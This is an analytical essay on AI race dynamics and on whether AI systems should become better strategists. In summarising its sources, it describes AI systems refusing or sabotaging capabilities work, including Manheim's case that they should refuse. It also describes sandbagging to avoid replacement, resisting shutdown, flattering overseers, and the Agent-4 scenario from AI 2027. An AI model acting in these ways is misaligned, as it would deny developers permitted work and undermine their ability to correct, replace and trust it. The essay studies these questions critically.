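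The gap may exist partly because it is hard to set a threshold for strategic skill. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen. It is much less clear what result in a negotiation or wargame would make a model too dangerous to release, especially when the same skill could help a user avoid a war. Developers could still measure the skill and publish the results without setting a threshold.

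### The attempt to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

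By September, Amodei wanted both slower AI progress and the tools to slow it. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposes that each company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

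Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not require a common auditor or testing method, and it sets no limit on speed.

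Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. If racing counts as defecting, then with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, racing is the better choice whatever the other company does.

But this leaves out the danger that gave the companies a reason to slow down. Suppose that if either company races, there is a probability d of a disaster that costs both of them 5, leaving each with a payoff of −5. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − d) − 5d, or 5 − 10d. Slowing down together is still worth 3. So once d is above 20%, a company that expects the other to slow down does better by slowing down too. With d at 25%, the game looks like this:

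| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | −1.25, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −1.25 | −0.5, −0.5 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Both companies slowing down is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Here a company should slow down only if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do so.

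### What good advice could change

An adviser that estimated d correctly could change which game the companies believed they were playing. If they thought the risk was 10% and it was actually 25%, better advice would give them a reason to cooperate. If the risk was in fact 10%, a company would get 4 from racing alone and 3 from slowing down together, so a good adviser working only for that company would tell it to race. The adviser could still suggest a solution, such as a law that lowered the payoff from racing by more than 1 point, but someone with the power to pass and enforce the law would have to act on the suggestion.

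In the stag hunt, confidence in the other players matters as much as the payoffs. Suppose there are six companies, and the slowdown fails if any one of them races. If a company is 90% sure that each of the other five will slow down, and their choices are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five will. That is just short of the 60% it needs, so all six might race even though each trusted the others and wanted to slow down.

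Going first can help in a stag hunt, because if Anthropic visibly slows down, the other companies' best reply is to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, their best reply is still to race. A company can limit its losses by taking a small first step to find out which game it is in. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI followed Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would match a real slowdown, because admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice.

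Verification can help in both games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a company that secretly races keeps its advantage until the others notice. If that takes k rounds, the earlier condition for lasting cooperation becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs as before, δ has to be at least 0.5 if the others notice after one round, and at least 0.79 if they notice after three. Evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay. They would help much less if a company expected to gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed, because later rounds would then no longer matter to it.

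Evaluators' access is already a problem. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Payment could also be a problem, because an evaluator with a lot of income at stake has a reason to be lenient. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

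The companies also need to agree on what they are verifying. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. Two companies could agree not to reduce it too fast. But models also improve through later training and better tools, so a company could keep to the agreed limit and still race.

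### Incentives that advice leaves in place

China may value these outcomes differently. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race with the United States still ahead. If this made slowing down together worth only 2 to China, and its other payoffs stayed as in the table, China would race if the United States slowed down, because racing alone is worth 2.5. Even a perfect understanding of these payoffs would give the United States no reason to expect China to cooperate.

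Offering China something in return could raise its payoff above 2.5. Amodei instead wants tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips alongside the slowdown. The restrictions might reduce what China could gain by racing, but they also give China more reason to suspect that the aim is to keep it behind. China's foreign ministry dismissed his essay as fearmongering.

The United States might be able to slow down anyway. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies benefit from following close behind American ones, for example by training on the output of their models, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't. If this copying saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about as much time as American ones. Slowing down alone would then be less bad for the United States. If its value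 to the United States were 0 instead of −1.25, slowing down would be the better choice whatever China did. The United States would get 3 instead of 2.5 if China also slowed down, and 0 instead of −0.5 if China raced.

ChinaTalk's estimates are rough and don't apply to American companies competing with each other for customers and investors, but they show how much can depend on a factual question that better analysis might answer. Trump described the contest very differently at the signing of the accord, saying "You're going to have a winner and a loser," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If that were true, the two countries would have almost nothing to negotiate about.

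The talks with China have more modest aims. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected to exchange best practices for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In Payne's wargames, no model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report incidents and agree on which ones to pass on. Even then, the channel wouldn't show either side how fast the other was building AI.

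Binding law could change the companies' incentives. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could develop AI. One possible rule would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

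Trump opposes binding rules and could veto either law. Wiblin writes that after the November elections Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so many Republicans would have to join them. Competitors who instead agree voluntarily to hold back a product may break competition law. The American Conservative argues that a slowdown would create a cartel that protects companies like Anthropic from newcomers. If so, established companies would find it easier to agree on a slowdown, partly because others would bear the burden.

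### Deterrence as an alternative

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe mutual assured AI malfunction, a way to restrain an AI race without trust or a treaty. In their account, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and ultimately with strikes on its data centres. They think such projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

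The threat of sabotage would directly reduce the incentive to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 5 and slowing down together is worth 3. If sabotage cut the racing state's payoff to 0, a 40% chance of sabotage would remove the advantage of racing alone over slowing down together. The threat is also more believable than a threat to destroy cities, because a cyberattack is a much smaller step.

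The rival still has to know when to act, and Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is harder than the plan assumes. A state can count another's data centres and chips, but it may miss an improvement in methods that makes the same chips far more productive. Progress could also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and aggressive spying could provoke a conflict.

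False alarms are just as serious as missed threats. Suppose 10 of a rival's 100 large AI projects are attempts to gain dominance. If analysts correctly flag 8 of those 10 but also flag 18 of the 90 harmless projects (20%), only 8 of the 26 flagged projects, or 31%, are real threats. As with any deterrent threat, a rival that expects sabotage even when it holds back has less reason to hold back.

Better reasoning about what a rival is building, and why, would help with this. If AI analysts flagged only 5% of the harmless projects, 64% of the flagged projects would be real threats. If a state sabotaged every flagged project, more than a third of its targets would still be harmless.

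## The case for making AI systems better strategists

AI analysts that raised fewer false alarms would only help a state carry out a dangerous policy more accurately. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai suggests a more hopeful possibility, that AI systems with better judgement might recognise that the AI race itself is a mistake and help people to stop it. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

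Dai used to focus on making AI systems better at philosophy, so that aligned ones could guide people through the arrival of much more powerful AI. He now suspects that this may be too hard and offers strategic competence as a possibly easier alternative. His argument depends on five premises:

1. AI systems of roughly human ability are aligned well enough. Dai doesn't assert this. He offers the plan to people who are fairly confident of it but worry about what comes next.
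2. By default, the systems' strategic competence will lag behind their technical ability. The post needs this premise but states it outright only for philosophy.
3. With more strategic competence, the systems would see that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous for now, because they aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. Dai says that they "may" realise this.
4. They would then persuade people to pause, or help them to do it. Dai presents this too as a possibility.
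5. People could then carry out a pause. The argument needs this, but Dai doesn't defend it.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. The 70% is invented, and a plan with a one-in-six chance could still be worth trying. If people can't pause, the effort is probably wasted. It would be worse if the systems aren't aligned, because better strategy could help them take over, as Dai himself warns.

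### Whom the systems serve

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers leaving nearly all the work of managing AI risk, including safety research and strategic decisions, to AI systems. For this to go well, the systems must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people who rely on them. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, also thinks it safest to rely on systems only slightly more capable than the work requires.

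This gives Dai's proposal some extra support. If strategy is the last necessary skill AI systems develop, people will have to build a more powerful system before they can rely on it for the whole job. Improving strategy earlier would let them rely on a weaker and presumably safer system.

However, an AI adviser perfectly loyal to its developer would tell the company to race whenever racing benefited the company, as in the earlier example with a 10% risk of disaster. Dai's plan therefore requires systems that either care about everyone else who bears the risk or advise people who do.

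### Whether the skill will come anyway

Several people replied to Dai that strategic competence will arrive without special effort. Goldhaber, who writes about AI advisers, expects it largely to follow general ability. Another commenter thinks it fits the direction developers are already pushing. A third thinks better general reasoning would be enough. In this commenter's example, a future model asked whether to slow down might answer that the people who know most disagree dramatically about whether alignment is on track, so slowing down makes sense for anyone who doesn't want to take a big risk.

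That answer alone would be weak evidence of competence, because a model could repeat one of the many arguments about AI risk on the internet. The earlier test of changing one fact and asking again would give stronger evidence.

In a comment on Goldhaber's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Dai argued that AI systems learn much less from each example than people do, and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of data. The systems can therefore become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding, where data or feedback is plentiful, but can be expected to lag in philosophy and long-term real-world strategy.

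Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) provides some evidence of such a gap. In one test, the company gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to speed up the code. The goal and the score are fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude must use judgement to choose goals.

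Another Anthropic test suggests that judgement is improving too. The company found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's answer better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' answers better only about 20% of the time.

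Both the models and the judge came from Anthropic. The test also concerns decisions whose results usually become clear within one research session. A model could become very good at these decisions without getting better at deciding whether to build its successor, a choice for which the first clear feedback might be a disaster.

The commenters may be right that the skill will come, and Dai may still have a point about when. If AI systems can build their successors two years before they can judge whether they should, closing the gap eventually won't help much. A special project would have little to do if the gap is only a few weeks. Nobody in the discussion estimates how long it will be.

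### Why an AI system might not want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib makes the fullest argument that AI systems would choose to stop improving themselves. He starts from the familiar fear that a very capable AI system would pursue its own goals at people's expense. An AI system that builds a more capable successor faces the same risk from it. When Salib writes that a system fears something, he means only that it would act as if it did.

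His first claim is that an AI system could threaten its own goals even by building an improved version of itself. It may not be able to simply copy its goals into the successor, because what developers reward and what a system learns to pursue can differ. Suppose a company rewards an AI system for making paper clips, and the system makes them by bending wire. It may come to value bending for its own sake. If it then trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the original wanted wire bent, so it has built a powerful rival with different goals.

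Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and Salib describes a real example. An AI system learned to play a game in which it needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good idea. When the researchers put it in a version with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. A system can easily copy the reward formula into its successor, but it can't copy its learned goals separately from the rest of itself, because nobody knows how to find them among its billions of internal numbers.

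A system could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself. But if its goal is to bend as much wire as possible itself, each copy will want to do the bending, and the copies will compete. Running on faster hardware is safer for the system, but Salib points out that the system might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

His second claim is that most systems able to improve themselves would also recognise the danger. He considers three abilities a system might acquire: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Its behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires them.

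| Order of abilities | What the system does | Danger to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement, recognition, alignment | Improves itself, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, recognition | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| Recognition, improvement, alignment | Pauses from the start | Low |
| Recognition, alignment, improvement | Pauses from the start | Low |
| Alignment, recognition, improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
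| Alignment, improvement, recognition | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks AI systems will be able to recognise the risk first, then improve themselves, then solve alignment, because each is harder than the last. To recognise the risk, a system has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that understanding and must also be very good at AI research. Alignment is harder still because there are probably many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with the right goals. Human abilities fit this pattern, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment.

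He thinks alignment is the hardest problem. But he argues that if it were easier than improving AI, that would be good news, because people can already improve AI and so would probably solve alignment soon.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems get to decide. People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the systems did, but could lose it by building superhuman AI themselves.

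So far, AI systems either haven't objected to building more capable successors or haven't managed to prevent it. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, so it is already doing much of the work that goes into its successors. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, which is about systems that plan in pursuit of their own goals and explicitly excludes tools that people use to improve AI. But if such tools are enough to build superhuman AI, the pause he predicts may never happen.

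Salib and Dai also disagree about how much understanding a pause would take. Salib thinks recognising the risk is easy, and reports that GPT-4 could already explain the argument, including how it applies to AI systems that build other AI systems. If that is all a pause takes, Dai's project is unnecessary. Dai points out that a large number of people haven't refused to work on more powerful AI. Many of them must have heard the argument, so being able to explain it, as GPT-4 could, isn't enough. A person or a system also has to judge whether the argument is correct, weigh it against the benefits, and act on the result. In experiments on simple games by Sobotka and colleagues, models failed at the last of these steps.

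### Improving without being replaced

A comment on Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* contains the strongest objection to this line of argument. The commenter guesses that the first AI system to match a top human researcher will be able to become much more capable fairly easily while keeping its values more or less intact. It could choose new material to learn from, as a person does, but far faster. It would also have access to its own program and the process that produced it, and rerunning that process with small changes would probably produce a similar system.

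The answer depends on how well the system can check its work. If each round of improvement had a 1% chance of spoiling the system's goals unnoticed, they would have about a 60% chance of being intact after 50 rounds. A system that could test its goals after every round and undo the bad changes would be much more likely to preserve them. Salib would presumably reply that nobody can yet read a system's learned goals, so the system would have no reliable test. But it could watch how the new version behaved, and it might accept an imperfect match, especially if the improvement would let it take over the world.

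Whether an AI system should build a successor also depends on what would happen if it refused. Suppose a system rates its present prospects at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A successor that shared its goals would raise them to 100, and one that didn't would reduce them to 0. The system should then build a successor only if it is more than 60% sure of passing on its goals. Now suppose that if it refuses, there is an 80% chance that a rival company's AI will build a powerful successor, which would cut the first system's prospects to 10. Refusing is then worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20, so the system should build a successor if it is more than 20% sure of passing on its goals.

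Another commenter on Manheim's post makes the same point, arguing that AI systems may reason, as people do now, that some other company's AI will go ahead anyway. The commenter adds that developers will tend to select systems that hold whatever beliefs make them productive, such as the belief that current methods for aligning successors work well enough.

Salib's third claim is that AI systems could overcome this problem together more easily than people can, because they might be able to show each other their code or predict each other as copies, and because there may be only a few of them at first. Salib acknowledges that sharing code would help only if the other system could understand it. Being copies isn't enough either, since two copies of GPT-5 nearly always ended up at war in Chupilkin's games. A system would have to know that it was dealing with a copy and take this into account.

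Dai's first premise is still needed even though Salib's argument applies to misaligned systems, because a misaligned system would pause only until it could align a successor with itself. A commenter on Dai's post gives an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how superhuman AI might arrive. In it, an AI system called Agent-4 holds back research that its developer could use to replace it, until it has worked out how to align its successor with itself. Agent-4 understands the danger Salib describes, but its delay does people no good. For an aligned system, solving alignment would be a good reason to end the pause, because people would get what they wanted too.

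### Refusing to help

David Manheim thinks AI systems should refuse to do capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, he says he is writing largely for AI systems of the near future, in case they will listen when people won't.

He argues that these systems would have little to gain by helping. A model that works on its successor isn't improving itself, because its developer will discard it once the successor is ready. The developer will try to give the successor goals that suit the company but will probably fail, so the successor is unlikely to share the goals of either the old model or the company. Even a model that cared nothing for people could lose out, because unchecked competition among AI systems might be almost as bad for them as for humanity.

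Manheim also thinks that a system able to do this research would be able to see the problem. To make a successor behave as intended, the system has to understand the incentives its successor will have, and if it understood those, it would also see that its own work was self-defeating.

He admits that the argument may change nothing, because developers can punish refusal or try again until a model complies, and because the systems may be no better than people at acting together.

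Two participants in tabletop exercises, where people play governments, companies and AI systems, reported that players in AI roles had refused in this way. In one exercise, all the AI systems were misaligned, and they wouldn't build a superintelligence because they didn't expect to be able to control it. In another, the American AI refused to continue until the companies put people it trusted in power, and it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. Humans made these choices, so the exercises are weak evidence of what an AI system would do. But the second exercise shows that refusal can also be a way to gain power, because a system that can stop work can demand something in return for resuming it.

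Even a well-meant refusal can alarm people. In a third exercise, an aligned AI openly told the other players that it was holding back its abilities. They were horrified because they took this as a sign of misalignment.

### Why Dai prefers assistance

Dai has two objections to refusal. First, the systems may not be strategically competent enough to decide to refuse, a problem his own project is meant to address. Second, a system that refuses its developer's instructions is misaligned with that developer, so companies could probably correct it with the techniques they already use for other unwanted behaviour. He credits a similar point to a commenter called tanae. Another person, replying to Manheim, notes that methods for making an AI system do its best on low-stakes work could help an irresponsible developer get around a refusal.

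Under Dai's plan, some people would deliberately make AI systems better strategists, and the systems would work with people towards a global pause through argument, persuasion and advice. People could reject the advice, ask for the reasons behind it, or compare it with another system's advice. This would avoid the kind of resistance Salib imagines, in which AI systems corrupt research data, plant bugs and produce false results to stop people from building anything more powerful. Someone who discovered this sabotage could not easily tell whether the system was protecting humanity or only itself.

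However, a developer doesn't always want a system's assistance. A system does its job when it helps an official who has asked how to arrange a pause, but if it brings up the subject with every user against its developer's instructions, it is as misaligned, in Dai's sense, as one that refuses to work. The plan therefore needs people who want the advice and are in a position to ask for it.

Developers could also train a model not to reach that conclusion before anyone asks it. One commenter worries that companies will reward models for playing down the risks of more powerful AI, and that this will succeed in biasing the models against assessing those risks accurately. Goldhaber also expects developers to have an incentive to do this. Someone replying to Manheim finds it hard to imagine a company listening if its automated safety researcher said the company had to slow down. In their view, the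 best arguments might be hard for people to follow, the company would badly want to continue, and its leaders would press staff to train the objection out of the model.

This problem affects assistance as well as refusal, though probably to a lesser degree. A model's refusal affects only its own developer's work, whereas advice can reach governments, journalists and rival companies, which can consult models from several developers. To suppress the conclusion everywhere, a company would need its competitors to suppress it too.

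Outsiders could also look for signs of this training by describing two technologies with the same benefits, risks and chances of agreement with rivals, and calling one AI and the other something else. If a model recommended caution for everything except AI, its developer would need to explain why. The test would work only if the model didn't recognise the disguised question, and it would miss a model that had become reckless about every technology.

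### From advice to a pause

One commenter on Dai's post thinks that people lack coordination rather than advice, and that AI systems will be different because they will eventually have much more influence. The commenter thinks refusal by AI systems is the most likely reason for avoiding rapid self-improvement, but expects that in most such cases the refusal would succeed only because the systems had taken over, which means people would not have chosen the pause.

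The AI company employees who asked their government for help with slowing down also support this comment, since they saw the danger without a machine's help. But strategic competence includes both recognizing that a race is dangerous and working out an agreement that every side would accept, and people may still be bad at the second. Another commenter worries that no good cooperative strategy exists, but hopes that a reasonably intelligent and impartial system could recommend one to everyone.

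Anthropic says such an agreement would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. A skilled adviser could help a lot with these terms, for instance by finding a condition for restarting that doesn't favour the company in the lead.

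Verification is harder. Anthropic says that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and that a company that secretly continued training could take the lead. The inspections and trust needed for earlier arms control treaties took decades to build. An AI adviser might quickly design a better inspection system, but governments would still have to agree to let inspectors in.

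Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. If the others would too, a good inspection scheme could remove most of the obstacle to a joint slowdown. If some would rather race whatever the others do, their incentives would also have to change.

A good strategist might also see the danger and still advise against the pause on offer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that, as people learn more, the trade-offs can come to weigh against the available ways of slowing down even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. For example, a pause that bound only the most careful companies could give the lead to the others. Anthropic gives much the same reason for doubting that one company stopping by itself would achieve much, although a company could do that immediately. Dai's third premise could therefore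 hold without the fourth, because a system could agree that self-improvement was too dangerous and still find no version of a pause worth recommending.

Anthropic also mentions the possibility Dai hopes for, that AI systems might be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they became able to build their successors but couldn't solve alignment. Anthropic presents this as one of several possibilities, and says it is least certain about how alignment would turn out in this future.

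### Advisers that rivals share

Like Dai, Goldhaber wants AI systems to have better judgement, but he is mostly concerned with the systems that people consult rather than those that might build their successors. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, he argues that people face enormous and complicated choices about technology and could make them better with trusted AI advisers. Fearon's observation that leaders in a crisis seldom learn about an opponent's strength from its behaviour suggests that human decisions have much room for improvement.

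Goldhaber sets three conditions. People must trust their advisers, the advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods to find out what is true, and different advisers must share enough common ground to trust each other's reasoning. If all three hold, he expects the advisers to warn against an uncontrolled acceleration of AI if it is dangerous, and people to be able to coordinate in response.

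The last condition matters because good advice to one side can be useless if the other side's is bad. In the earlier stag hunt, there is a 25% chance of disaster if either company races. Company A's adviser gets this right, but company B's adviser puts the chance at 10%. On B's figures, if A slows down, B expects 4 from racing and 3 from slowing down. If A races, B expects 0.4 from racing and −0.5 from slowing down. B therefore races whatever A does. A can foresee this, so it races too, because it expects −0.5 from racing and −1.25 from slowing down alone.

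A single wrong estimate leaves B playing a prisoner's dilemma while A plays a stag hunt. Goldhaber warns of this in his later post, describing some groups listening to cautious models while others race ahead. Correcting B's estimate would make the game a stag hunt for both, but A also has to know that the estimate has changed. A needs to be at least 60% sure that B will slow down, so if it still thinks the chance is only 50%, it will race. Shared advisers could give each side the right estimate and let it know what the other has heard.

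Goldhaber describes two ways this might happen. In the first, nearly everyone has a trusted adviser. The advisers point out that most people stand to lose from an uncontrolled acceleration, and that other people's advisers are telling them the same thing. Once people know that most others agree, and that the others know it too, they become willing to act on views they had kept to themselves, and their pressure stops the race. In the second, governments have the advisers, which explain what game the governments are playing and what equipment and institutions could verify an agreement.

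Governments may be easier to persuade about pandemics than about an AI race. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on global problems, the researcher Carl Shulman discusses how credible AI advisers could have enabled people to avoid COVID-19. Hardly any government gains from a pandemic, so the main problem is knowing what to do and being believed. In an AI race, a government might understand the advice and still prefer a chance of winning.

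Advisers from different countries may not reach the same conclusions either. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann implies that perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions can't keep disagreeing once they know each other's conclusions. Goldhaber cites the theorem as a reason to think that good reasoning might lead to shared reasoning, but he lists good reasoning and shared reasoning separately because AI systems aren't perfectly rational. Rival governments would also have reason to suspect each other's advisers. A Chinese official who heard an American company's model recommend a pause might wonder whether the company had trained it to recommend one while the United States was ahead.

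For this reason Goldhaber insists that nobody should build advisers to promote a particular policy. If a developer decides the answer in advance, people have no reason to trust the adviser and can't coordinate around its advice. Similarly, if the researchers in Dai's project judged a model's competence by whether it recommended a pause, they could end up with a model that had learned which answer they liked. They would instead have to score it on other strategic questions and accept whatever it concluded about AI.

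Goldhaber lists other doubts about his own idea. Advisers might flatter users by confirming what they already believe. People might be unable to verify that advice is good, or to tell honest advisers from the many that companies will advertise as honest. People might also gradually hand over their decisions to the systems. Building trustworthy advisers might take much longer than building more capable AI, in which case the advice to slow down would come too late.

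## The case against: the same skill in the wrong hands

Better strategic reasoning could be disastrous in an AI system with the wrong goals. A system seeking power would have to work out which people to win over, what to keep quiet about and when to act. Strategic competence helps with all of this, and Wei Dai concedes that his plan could backfire for that reason.

### How confident one has to be

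Let p be the probability that the systems are aligned. If they are, better strategy lowers the chance of a catastrophe by B. If they aren't, it raises that chance by H. Improving their strategy then reduces the overall risk if

pB > (1 − p)H,

which is the same as p > H/(B + H).

Suppose B is 0.05 and H is 0.10. Then p must exceed 0.10/0.15, or two thirds. Someone who puts p at 90% expects the work to reduce the risk by 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 50% expects the work to increase the risk by 2.5 points. The values of B and H are invented, but the threshold depends only on the ratio between them.

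| Harm if misaligned, compared with benefit if aligned | p must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 67% |
| Four times as large | 80% |
| Ten times as large | 91% |

H could easily be larger than B, because the benefit depends on people's cooperation. If a pause would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, but good advice had only a one-in-four chance of producing a pause, B would be 0.05. A misaligned system could do harm without anyone signing a treaty, but only if people failed to stop it, so H also depends on how often better strategy would turn a failed attempt into a successful one.

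Dai replies that he offers the plan only to people who are fairly confident that the systems are aligned. By their estimates, the plan is worth the risk, but others also bear that risk if they are wrong. Suppose ten research groups make honest estimates of p that scatter around 60%. The most optimistic group will probably be above two thirds, and it can do the work without the others.

### Whether the skill would come anyway, and when

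The calculation compares systems that have the skill with systems that never get it, but several of Dai's commenters expect the skill to arrive with general ability. If there is an 80% chance that it would arrive in time without special effort, the work makes a difference in only a fifth of cases. B and H are then both divided by five. The threshold for p stays at two thirds, but someone who puts p at 90% now expects the work to reduce the risk by only 0.7 points.

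Timing can also change the threshold. Suppose the work gives AI systems the skill a year earlier, when they couldn't take over however well they planned. A misaligned system would gain little from having the skill early, and would have had it anyway by the time the system became dangerous. If this cuts H to 0.02 and leaves B at 0.05, p only has to exceed 29%. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it fails if the work comes late, when the systems have the technical ability to take over and poor planning is one of the few things preventing a takeover.

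Improving strategic skill early can also make misalignment harder to detect. A misaligned system that is bad at strategy may act too soon and reveal itself, which gives people a chance to change how they train it, whereas a better strategist would foresee their reaction and wait.

There may not be much time to get the order right. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its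 July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These findings concern one company, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence behind them. If they are roughly right, a two-year project to improve AI judgement might finish after the systems it was meant for had built their successors.

### A pause that ends when the system is ready

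A misaligned system with good judgement might also put off building a successor, but only until it could make the successor share its goals. This happens in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. OpenBrain's researchers can't set a system's goals directly or check what they are.

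Unlike Agent-2, Agent-3 is not mostly aligned, though it doesn't work against the company either. It has learned to do what looks good to its trainers. When staff ask about the AI race, it says that there are serious theoretical concerns but that current methods seem to be working well, which strikes them as a sober answer. The company also starts using Agent-3 for strategic advice. It does well on short-term decisions, but its flattery makes it less helpful with decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate. Dai's plan depends on decisions of the second kind, so a manager would be mistaken to trust Agent-3 because of its record.

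In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and is then trained much further, mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. Its goals end up in conflict with the company's. It deliberately does poor work on research that would lead to its replacement, while looking for a way to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. The company's researchers become suspicious, but their evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By the following month, Agent-4 has built Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

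Agent-4's delay gives people very little time. In the story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at 60 times human speed, so in one month they do as much thinking as a person could in 1.5 million years. Human researchers who hoped to solve alignment first would be competing with that much thinking.

A story isn't evidence that any of this will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they compare predicting Agent-4's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In a note added in November 2025, they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such systems and that their median dates were somewhat later.

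The best reply is that a selfish delay is still a delay, and that people may notice it. A system that secretly holds back has to do worse work than it could, which is partly why OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious. If two committee members had changed their votes, the company would have stopped using Agent-4, as it does in the story's other ending. However, AI Futures Project, which published the story, later wrote a different version, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, because it thought that such a capable and misaligned system might plausibly resist being shut down.

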